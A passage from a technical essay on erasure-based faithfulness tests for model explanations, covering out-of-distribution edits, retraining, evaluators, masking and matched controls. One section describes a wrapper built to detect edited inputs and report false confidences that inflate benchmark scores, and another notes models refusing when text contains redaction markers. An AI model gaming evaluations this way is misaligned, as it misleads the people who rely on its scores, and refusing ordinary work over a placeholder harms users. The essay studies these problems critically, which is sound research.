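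| Dataset | Comprehensiveness (higher is better): ordinary | Comprehensiveness: counterfactual | Sufficiency (lower is better): ordinary | Sufficiency: counterfactual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | −1.54 | 15.38 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | −17.05 | −12.69 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | −1.51 | −1.24 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | −7.42 | −5.97 |
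| SST-2 | 56.11 | 48.98 | −0.91 | 2.70 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, most on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Sufficiency changed most on SNLI. The best SNLI fragments that random search found made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did, while the counterfactually trained model lost 15.38 points. An average SNLI pair has about 24 tokens, so the smallest fragments contained one or two.

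Hase and colleagues think this happens because the scores are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs, where it is easier to find fragments that push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. On SNLI, ordinary models may also learn shortcuts, since a word such as "not" often marks a contradiction in such datasets. Shortcuts may not explain the result, though, because the counterfactually trained models could learn the same ones, and even their best fragments leave them much less confident.

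The table doesn't show how much of the ordinary model's 55.78 on BoolQ was an artefact. Counterfactual training produces a different model, trained to answer with half or more of the text missing. That model may have learned to use several clues where the ordinary model relied on one. Removing any selection would then affect its answers less, even if none of the 55.78 was an artefact. Hase and colleagues made this argument against Hooker and colleagues.

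Counterfactual training can affect which explanation method looks best. On BoolQ, random search scored higher than LIME on comprehensiveness for ordinary models (55.78 to 52.02), but LIME scored higher for counterfactually trained models (36.25 to 31.62).

The experiments never isolate the effect of the random seed on the scores, so they don't show whether accidents of training caused the differences. If the seed mattered mainly for unfamiliar inputs, scores should vary more among the ten ordinary models than among the ten counterfactually trained ones. For random search, the published margins of error were smaller after counterfactual training for comprehensiveness on all six datasets, but larger for sufficiency on five of the six. These margins combine variation between seeds with variation between texts, so they are only weak evidence either way.

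Scores can also shift when the original text is unlike the training data, even before editing. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on Yelp reviews and removed randomly chosen tokens from several kinds of text. Normalised comprehensiveness was 0.12 on Yelp reviews, 0.17 on sentences from film reviews and 0.19 on full film reviews. The rise is misleading because random tokens were no better as explanations for the film reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend comparing every score with a random baseline.

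### What is unfamiliar to a large language model?

Hase and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to a chatbot, which doesn't learn one narrow task from one dataset. Its training data probably include censored documents, broken web pages and forms with empty fields, and it also learns to respond to incomplete requests. Edited texts can therefore be more or less familiar to it, and an unusual text doesn't necessarily lead to an erratic answer.

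Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual edited texts are for two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They calculated how improbable each of 200 original film review sentences was under the model, and counted an edited sentence as out of distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of them. The table gives the percentage of edited sentences that were out of distribution, with ranges over three ways of choosing which words to edit.

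| Edit | Gemma trained on this task | General instruction-following Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replacement words written by another model | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask symbol | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| Symbol for an unknown word | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

Nearly every sentence with mask symbols was out of distribution for the general model, and attention masking also did badly. These two rules worked best for Hase and colleagues' ordinary classifiers, so their recommendation doesn't apply to this kind of model.

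Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the low figures for the task-trained model as robustness. But training a model only to output labels may also make it worse at judging how probable a text is, in which case the measure no longer works. Another of their results does suggest that the task-trained model was less sensitive to the edit. They ranked several explanation methods by how many words had to change before the prediction flipped. The rankings agreed well across all the replacement rules for the task-trained model, but for the general model they agreed only when another model had written the replacements.

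No one appears to have made a comparable measurement on the largest current models. It requires the probability of every input token, which many commercial services don't return. No one appears to have run an equivalent of the ten-seed experiment on a frontier model either, which would mean training it from scratch ten times. No study seems to compare a missing passage, a missing sentence, scattered missing words, a placeholder and a false fact on the same questions. The comparison below therefore combines results from different models and tasks.

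### Missing passages and sentences

A missing passage is probably the least unusual of the five, because search systems return different numbers of passages for different questions and the passages that remain still read normally. The change in length or order may still affect the model. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that changing the number or position of tokens can affect an explanation separately from any change in meaning. They consider separating the two effects a major challenge.

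Deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun without a referent, but the model may often miss the gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify what someone has left out of poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The models had difficulty with this, and on poems and number sequences they did worse when less was missing. This suggests that models seldom detect short, unmarked deletions, although a gap that a model can't identify could still affect its output.

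### Scattered missing words

Deleting individual words leaves ungrammatical text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the inputs of five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. Deleting words and replacing them with function words such as "the" did the most harm. Scrambling the letters inside words did less, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least. Garg and Beck always left the answer in the text, so its removal can't explain the errors, but some deleted words may have been needed to connect the answer with the question.

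The models often gave the right answer despite the damage. To see how, Garg and Beck copied internal values from the undamaged run into the damaged one. In the early layers, copying had the most effect at the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at the undamaged words and finally at the position where the model writes its answer. They take this as a sign that the model repairs the context as it processes it. If so, deleting a single word can produce a low comprehensiveness score because the model has reconstructed the word from its surroundings.

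The most direct evidence on current models comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026). They removed all the nouns from MNLI, whose questions ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's most frequent answer then made up 87 percent of its responses, up from 52 percent with the original text. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 38 to 65 percent.

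Such a concentration can occur without a malfunction, because a model with no information about individual questions does best by giving the most common answer every time. The model's average probabilities are more revealing. Suppose that the three answers are equally common and the model handles texts without nouns correctly. Removing the nouns should make its predictions less certain but leave the average probability of each answer at one third. If the average for "neither" rises to 0.60, missing information can't explain the increase.

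Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied a similar idea by subtracting each answer's average score over all the questions and then choosing the answer with the highest remaining score. This correction reduced the fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek kept 22 percent of its advantage over guessing before the correction and 49 percent after it. The shortened texts still contained the information behind these recovered answers, but a general preference for one answer had hidden it.

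The preference for one answer was weaker in the two OLMo 3 models. The correction made little difference on two other datasets. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, returned no scores to correct, so its result may still include such a preference.

The oddness of the edited inputs can't explain the whole loss either. With nouns removed, GPT-4o kept 56 percent of its advantage over guessing on MNLI but only 26 percent on ANLI, a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. The edit makes sentences odd in both datasets, but the remaining words, such as negations, more often indicate the answer in MNLI.

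Models can tolerate much more editing when the task is recognisable. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), deleting parts of a problem's description hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points after three or four deletions. Even without an identifier that gave the problem away, accuracy collapsed only after at least 80 percent of the words had been removed. The models may have been helped by memory of the problems, so the result shows that they coped with incomplete text, but not that they needed only the remaining words.

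### Visible placeholders

A placeholder keeps the sentence's structure and marks where text is missing, but some placeholders are less familiar to the model than others. The text used to train GPT-2, an early text-generating model, did not contain mask symbols. *ICE* kept only the selected tokens and counted how often they preserved the prediction better than the same number of random tokens. For evidence chosen by attention, this win rate was 59.8 percent when *ICE* deleted the other tokens but only about 13 percent when it replaced them with special symbols.

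Readable labels are probably more familiar to current models. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes systems that replace names and telephone numbers with labels such as "[PERSON_1]" before a text reaches the model, and *Redakto* (2026) reports that texts redacted for privacy can remain useful for a range of tasks. But a label also adds information. "Brandt grew up in [CITY_1]" shows that the text originally named a city, whereas deleting the sentence without a marker does not.

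Pawar and colleagues found that replacing client features with "[UNKNOWN]" changed the models' choice of advisor less often than replacing them with contrasting values. This is some reassurance about placeholders, because a placeholder that badly disrupted the models should have caused more changes. Their sufficiency test is more doubtful because it replaced all but one of a client's features, and few real client profiles look like that.

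Many placeholders together can also favour certain answers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, and measure it by comparing how often a model chooses each answer for original and edited inputs. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, among other models, on medical multiple-choice questions with some of the words replaced by "UNKWORDS". A simple linear correction of the model's outputs reduced the bias, which suggests that the edit had not destroyed all the relevant information inside the model. However, because their measure counts chosen answers, it can also register as bias a model's reasonable choice of the most common answer when the evidence is gone.

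Chat models may also have learned to be cautious with incomplete text. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that unnatural edits can cause models to refuse. For example, a model might decline to answer the museum question whenever the text contains "[REDACTED]", even if the marker covers only the opening hours. Its confidence in "Norway" would then fall because of a learned habit, not an accident of initialisation. Hase and colleagues' third step would be false, but the score would still be poor evidence about sentences 2 and 3.

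Comparing the selection with random text of the same length helps, because the placeholder or deletion affects both, but the result still depends on the replacement rule. *ICE* used such a control to test seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, both when deleting tokens and when replacing them with tokens from other texts. On e-SNLI, evidence chosen by attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the rates were 77.3 and 77.5 percent.

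On long film reviews, the difference for Llama 3.2 was reversed, with 71.3 percent for deletion and 91.8 percent for filled gaps. *ICE* suggests that deleting most of a long review damages it more than filling the gaps does. It presents the filled texts as more natural, but its own example, "gorgeous a seductive an", isn't ordinary English. So when the two rules disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one to trust.

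### False facts

Changing "Trondheim" to "Lyon" leaves a grammatical sentence of the same length, so its form is as familiar to the model as the original's. A second language model can write more extensive edits. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses one to make its edits more realistic than deleting words or replacing them at random. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment, model-written replacements were by far the least unusual edits for the general Gemma model.

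An edit can bias the test even when its wording resembles the training data. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that text written by a model may contain hidden patterns that affect other models, for example because models favor text in their own style. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the model writing the replacements could flip a prediction by exploiting a shortcut, without changing the meaning that a reader would consider important.

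An edited passage can also have strange content when its form is normal. If it moves the museum's architect to Lyon, it may contradict what the model learned about a famous building, and the model may reasonably discount it. A test based on the probability of the whole text could easily miss this, because one surprising name has little effect on the total for a long passage. That name may still make the model reject the new evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-7B rejected the new evidence more often when the altered year was more than a century off.

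## Repairing the tests, and how scores can still be inflated

A text with missing words is usually easy to tell from a complete one, and a model can exploit the difference. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this with a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.) The wrapper contains a detector, a second small model trained to recognise complete texts, selected evidence on its own, and texts without their evidence. For the two edited kinds, it also guesses which label the classifier chose for the full text. The wrapper then responds as follows:

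- For a complete text, it passes on the classifier's output unchanged.
- For selected evidence alone, it reports a confidence of 1 in the guessed label.
- For a text without its evidence, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

A perfect wrapper around the museum model would still give "Norway" a probability of 0.90 when shown all six sentences, but it would give 1 for sentences 2 and 3 alone and 0 for the text without them. Comprehensiveness would rise from 0.55 to 0.90 and sufficiency would improve from 0.06 to −0.10, even though the answer and the selected sentences would not change.

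Hsia and colleagues tried this on ERASER's datasets, with the top 10 percent of tokens as the selection. The table shows comprehensiveness.

| Selection | Film reviews: original | Film reviews: wrapped | MultiRC: original | MultiRC: wrapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

With the wrapper, random tokens scored far higher than the best genuine method did without it. The random results for film reviews are identical to those printed for BoolQ, which suggests a copying error, but random tokens had the same advantage on MultiRC. Classification performance did not change on the film reviews, but it fell by up to 1.1 points on MultiRC, probably because the detector sometimes mistook a complete text for an edited one.

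Sufficiency improved much less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews. The original classifier was already 85.8 percent confident when given only the evidence, so the wrapper could improve sufficiency only slightly. Without the evidence it was still 77.7 percent confident, so the wrapper could raise comprehensiveness much more by lowering that confidence.

The experiment proves that two models can behave identically on complete texts and still get very different scores. A high score is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness if the developer could have optimised for it, for instance to climb a leaderboard. Developers can also inflate scores unintentionally, as SelfCite's drift towards longer citations shows. But the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models contain anything like this detector. If a researcher tests a fixed model that was not trained on the scores, the remaining worry is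 how the model happens to react to unfamiliar text, which most of the proposed repairs address.

### Retraining on the edited data

Hooker and colleagues proposed training a new model for which the gaps are normal. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works on image classifiers in three steps:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour.
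3. Train new networks from scratch on the edited training images and measure their accuracy on the edited test images.

If a ranking is good, removing the inputs it ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than removing inputs at random. By this standard, several popular methods, including plain gradients, were no better than random. The test takes a lot of computation because separate networks have to be trained for each explanation method. Hooker and colleagues created 540 edited datasets, 270 of them for training, and trained five networks on each training set, for a total of 1,350 networks.

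They acknowledge that the retrained networks are not the ones being explained, but argue that if accuracy falls, the original network very likely found the removed pixels informative. This is less certain than it sounds, because a retrained model can learn to use clues that the original ignored, such as "Norwegian" in the museum text. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may simply have been redundant.

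A retrained model can also learn from the position of the gaps. If a method always removes the first words of positive reviews and the last words of negative ones, the new model can predict the label from where the gaps are. Its accuracy then stays high even if the missing words were important.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed importance maps in ways that used neither the model nor the data, and so could not add information about the model. ROAR scores often improved anyway, because the test gives blurry maps better scores. A better ROAR score therefore does not by itself show that a map contains more information about the model.

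### A separate evaluator

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduces EVAL-X, which is meant to catch selectors that encode the answer in their choice of features. EVAL-X trains one evaluator to predict the correct label from inputs in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each feature. Because the features are hidden at random, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which ones are missing. The researcher then gives the evaluator the selected features and measures its accuracy.

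In the clearest case, a system called L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together, classified 96.0 percent of handwritten digit images correctly from a single selected pixel. The selector had encoded the digit in the pixel's position. Given the same pixels, the EVAL-X evaluator was right only 11.4 percent of the time, close to chance for ten digits. When Jethani and colleagues instead trained a predictor on random masks, its accuracy was 93.8 percent, and the evaluator reached 86.7 percent with the selected pixels.

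The evaluator, too, can receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. The images have 784 pixels, so the coin tosses leave about 392 visible and almost never just one. This hardly matters here, because one pixel carries little information about a digit anyway. It could matter more with short text selections, although Jethani and colleagues found that the evaluator's results were similar to those of separate models trained on each set of features.

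Hsia and colleagues raised a more serious objection by building selectors that the evaluator fails to detect. One takes the label the classifier gave a film review and selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data, without examining how the classifier reached it. The classifier was 92.5 percent accurate, and the evaluator reached 83.7 percent with ten such words and 92.4 percent with a hundred. They count a selector as detected only if accuracy drops by more than 10 percent, so this one passed. A second selector searches for words that copies of the evaluator give the desired label.

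The evaluator measures whether a selection predicts the correct label. In a sense it is right about the typical words, since "superb" and "moving" are evidence of a positive review. But the original classifier may have used completely different words, and EVAL-X never runs that classifier on edited text.

### Masking during fine-tuning

Developers can prepare the model they intend to use for texts with hidden tokens, instead of training a second model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) did this with RoBERTa in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. During fine-tuning, the training stage for a specific task, they left half of each batch of texts complete. For each text in the other half, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and hid that share of the tokens. The varying rate prepares the model for both nearly empty and nearly complete texts, whereas Hase and colleagues'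 counterfactual training used a few fixed rates.

Accuracy on complete texts did not fall on average across 16 datasets, though training took about twice as many passes through the data. With every token masked, ordinary models did worse than always giving the most common label, a clear sign of erratic behaviour. The specially trained models matched that baseline.

Madsen and colleagues also checked whether each masked test set was familiar to the model. They recorded the model's internal values on randomly masked texts and tested whether its values on the masked test set followed the same distribution. Only the specially trained models passed consistently. Passing can't prove that the inputs are familiar, but earlier researchers who retrained models had not checked this.

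This test scores an explanation method by masking the tokens the method ranks as most important, recalculating the importance of the rest, and repeating until every token is masked. Recalculating helps with redundant evidence, because a second copy of a clue becomes important once the first is gone. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On film review sentences, it was 12.2 percent for a gradient method and 51.6 percent for masking each token in turn. Masking each token in turn has the familiar advantage of using the same operation as the test.

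The main advantage of this repair is that the tested model can also be the deployed one. It doesn't help with a model already in use, because the extra training produces a different model. It also wouldn't stop a wrapper like Hsia and colleagues', which could detect a mask symbol just as easily if the symbol were common in training. Madsen and colleagues left generative models to future work.

### Small random removals

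Removing less text at a time also keeps an input closer to the original. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine this with fine-tuning. They train a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fixed share of the features randomly masked, and the test never removes more than that share. For a text of 200 tokens with 40 selected and a limit of 10 percent, the test removes a random 20 of the selected tokens, repeats this with other random sets and averages the results. It does the same with 20 of the 160 unselected tokens.

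To find out whether this improves the test, they replaced more and more of a good explanation with noise, so they knew the correct order of the resulting explanations. On small photographs explained by a method called GradCAM, the order given by ordinary removal of important pixels had a correlation of −0.81 with the correct order, meaning that the noisier explanations mostly scored better. The correlation was −0.99 for ROAR and 0.60 for F-Fidelity.

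The advantage disappeared on text. Ordinary removal recovered the order almost perfectly for film review sentences and BoolQ, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for language tasks in which the model tolerates missing words. This is encouraging, but the noise increased in steps of 20 percentage points, so the test only had to detect large differences in quality. The results also don't show whether a particular score, such as 0.55, is too high.

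Small removals can give a complete selection too low a score when evidence is redundant. Suppose the museum text also included the sentence "The museum's architect spent her childhood in Norway", and the model selected it along with sentences 2 and 3. If the test removed any one of the three, the other two would still support the answer. The selection could then score close to zero, even though removing all three sentences would take the evidence away.

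### Replacing evidence with natural text

Another repair replaces the selected evidence with different evidence instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple reason to prefer replacement. Two reviews might differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, which leads the model to label the first positive and the second negative. Deleting that word makes the reviews identical, so the model must give both the same label. Only one label changes, and a test that counts changed labels rejects the selection in the other review even though both selections are correct. Measuring changes in probability reduces this problem, because the model's confidence in its original label can fall for both reviews.

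Ge and colleagues instead search for new values of the selected features that change the prediction. If a model predicts from someone's age group, 10 to 16, that the person is a student, the search might try 35 to 48. Their score is:

score = share of predictions that change / average size of the edit

The basic version needs only the model's answers, so it works even when a service hides probabilities. In a test on a simple model whose weights showed which features mattered, the score was among those that agreed best with the weights.

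For longer texts, a second language model can write the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used this method to test how many words must change before a prediction changes. They trained the second model to fill masked gaps so that the text fits a requested label. It first replaces the tokens that an explanation ranks highest. If the prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10 percent, up to half of the text.

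### Erasing information or keeping the input natural

A fluent replacement can restore the information the test was supposed to remove. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that identifies a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful explanation selects the snow. But if an image generator fills the selected area to match the rest of the picture, it adds more snow, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation appears wrong.

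The same can happen in the museum text. If a language model fills the gap in "Brandt grew up in ___", the mention of Norwegian paintings may lead it to write "Bergen". The answer then remains "Norway", so the selected sentence looks unimportant. Asking the model for a city in another country avoids this, but then the edit adds false evidence as well as removing the original.

Picard and colleagues measured the conflict on image classifiers using eleven replacement rules, including black, average colours and several kinds of noise. They recorded how much each rule weakened the signals behind the model's predictions, and how far the edited images were from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. The rules that erased the most information also produced the images farthest from the training data.

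The choice of rule changed which explanation methods did best when important pixels were removed. Picard and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that two features have weights of 2 and 1 and values of 1 and 5:

output = 2 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 7

Setting the first feature to zero changes the output by 2, and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, so the second looks more important. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to a feature changes the output by half the feature's weight on average, which is 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so with this edit the first looks more important. The results disagree even though the inputs are familiar and the model behaves predictably. The two edits measure different things, so retraining would not make them agree.

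Rankings were more stable in the opposite test, which starts from a blank image and adds the important pixels first. But 80 percent of the score came from images far outside the training distribution. The stable rankings may therefore mainly reflect how quickly each method produces images like those in the training data. Something similar could happen in sufficiency tests on text.

Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image, designed for each model, that produces almost no activity in the layer just before the output. It achieved a better balance than the standard rules. But creating it requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on images.

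### What works through an interface

The table shows which repairs a researcher can use on a model behind a commercial service.

| Repair | Problem it reduces | Model the result describes | Possible through an interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | Unfamiliar gaps | A new model for each explanation method | No |
| Separate evaluator (EVAL-X) | Labels hidden in the pattern of the selection | The evaluator | Yes, but it doesn't test the original model |
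| Masking during fine-tuning | Unfamiliar masks | The fine-tuned model, which may be the deployed one | Only if the service allows suitable fine-tuning |
| F-Fidelity | Unfamiliar gaps and large removals | A fine-tuned copy | Only the small removals |
| Natural replacements | Broken or incomplete text | The original model | Yes |

Retraining a frontier model for every explanation method would be extremely expensive, even for its developer. The realistic options for outside researchers are natural replacements and small removals, along with a control that requires no training.

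### A matched random control

The control repeats the edit on unselected text of the same length. In the museum example, sentences 2 and 3 have ten words in total, and so do sentences 4 and 6. The table adds two other pairs with eleven words each. The probabilities are invented.

| Sentences removed | Probability of "Norway" | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 and 3 (selected) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
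| 1 and 6 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

The average fall for the three unselected pairs is 0.06, so:

controlled comprehensiveness = 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49

Subtracting 0.35 from 0.84, the average probability after the control edits, gives the same figure. The unedited run cancels out, so the control compares edited texts only with other edited texts. Sufficiency works the same way. If the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.84 with only sentences 2 and 3, and an average of 0.32 with only one of the other pairs, the selection yields a probability 0.52 higher than random text of similar length does.

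None of these pairs includes sentence 5, about the Norwegian paintings. Suppose that removing only this nine-word sentence lowers the probability to 0.60. Including this fall of 0.30 with the other three raises the average fall to 0.12 and lowers controlled comprehensiveness to 0.43. The control would then subtract the effect of real evidence as if it were a side effect of editing. Leaving sentence 5 out of the control edits avoids this, but requires the researcher to decide in advance which text is irrelevant. Reporting each control edit separately is better, because a large fall after removing one unselected sentence suggests that the selection is missing evidence.

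Two edits of equal length can also disrupt the text to different degrees. Deleting sentences 2 and 3 makes it unclear who "she" is in sentence 4, while deleting the sentence about free admission causes no such confusion. The control also doesn't fix a test with redundant evidence, where both edits may have no effect.

A model built to inflate its score could also get around the random-removal control. Hsia and colleagues' detector could learn to recognise random removals and keep confidence at 0.90 after each one. Subtracting the control score would then leave the inflated score unchanged.

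*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) tested this kind of control on a system that passes retrieved documents to a language model. It compared deleting the passage traced to an answer with deleting the untraced passage closest to it in length that didn't contain the answer. Deleting the traced passage lowered accuracy by at least 73.4 points more. The effect is so large partly because the test used 64 questions that the system had previously answered correctly only when it had the traced passage. The result confirms that the pattern repeats on these questions, but it doesn't estimate the effect for questions in general.

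*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) applies the control to agents that search a network of linked texts. One condition removes every text the agent cited, and the other removes the same number of uncited texts that it could plausibly have found. The paper attributes any difference in accuracy to the information in the cited texts. This inference is too strong because cited texts may also have more links, and removing a well-connected text can cut the agent off from others. The uncited texts would also have to match the cited ones in number of links.

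Subtracting the effect of deleting neutral text sometimes leaves little. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) studies two models that predict whether a conference will accept a scientific paper. Deleting evidence from a paper moved one model's score by an average of 0.125 standard deviations, counting rises and falls alike. On the 93 papers with a comparable deletion of neutral text, deleting the evidence lowered the score by only 0.031 standard deviations more than deleting the neutral text did. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first ignores direction. But the interval for the difference, −0.073 to 0.011, includes zero, so it is unclear whether this model responded to the loss of evidence in particular.

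### Cues left by the edit

An edit can also leave cues that let a model detect missing evidence without understanding the text. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, looked for such cues in tests of whether a set of passages contains enough information to answer a question. Tests of whether a model used the passages measure something different, but they also create their cases by editing evidence.

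In their example, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho and another gives his year of birth. There are three ways to make this evidence insufficient:

- Deleting the second passage leaves one passage instead of two, so a program could detect the change by counting.
- Exchanging it for a passage about the film's awards keeps the number the same, but the new passage may share fewer words with the question.
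- Asking where the director was born leaves the passages unchanged, but the wording of the new question may give it away.

Chen and colleagues measured how often a simple cue ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence, where guessing would be right half the time. On IIRC, a dataset in which questions about the same article come with different numbers of passages, ranking by the number of passages alone was right 89.1 percent of the time. On NeoQA, where needed passages had been deleted but sets ranged from 1 to 120 passages, it was right only 56.3 percent of the time.

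A cue of this kind could distort the abstention tests described earlier. A model that declines to answer whenever the context is short would appear to detect missing evidence. The matched random control would reveal this behavior, because the model would also decline when an irrelevant passage is removed.

Exchanging passages solves the counting problem but can introduce another clue to which set is sufficient. For HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues replaced a needed passage with a related but unhelpful one. They then found the passage in each set that shared the fewest important words with the question, and comparing those overlaps identified the sufficient set 94.1 percent of the time. Adding the same 20 passages to both sets reduced this to 51.0 percent, because the passage with the least overlap was now usually one of the additions. A classifier that saw the passages without the question was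 still right 74.3 percent of the time because it had found some other difference between the sets.

The way a test makes evidence insufficient can also affect its difficulty. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the questions with insufficient evidence. With Deswal's plain prompt, all three models always abstained. The two tests also used different models, prompts and questions, but models probably find it harder to abstain when related passages almost answer a question than when the gap is obvious.

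Before testing a language model, researchers can audit for such cues by checking whether they can identify the edited cases from passage counts or shared words, or with a classifier given only part of the input. They can then repeat the analysis on pairs that match on the cue. Chen and colleagues' method for judging sufficiency was right 92.6 percent of the time on IIRC and 77.3 percent on pairs with equal numbers of passages, although it already corrects for the size of the set. Matching on one cue can leave another in place. When Chen and colleagues matched NeoQA pairs on the number of supporting passages, the sufficient set still had fewer passages overall in 831 of 832 pairs.
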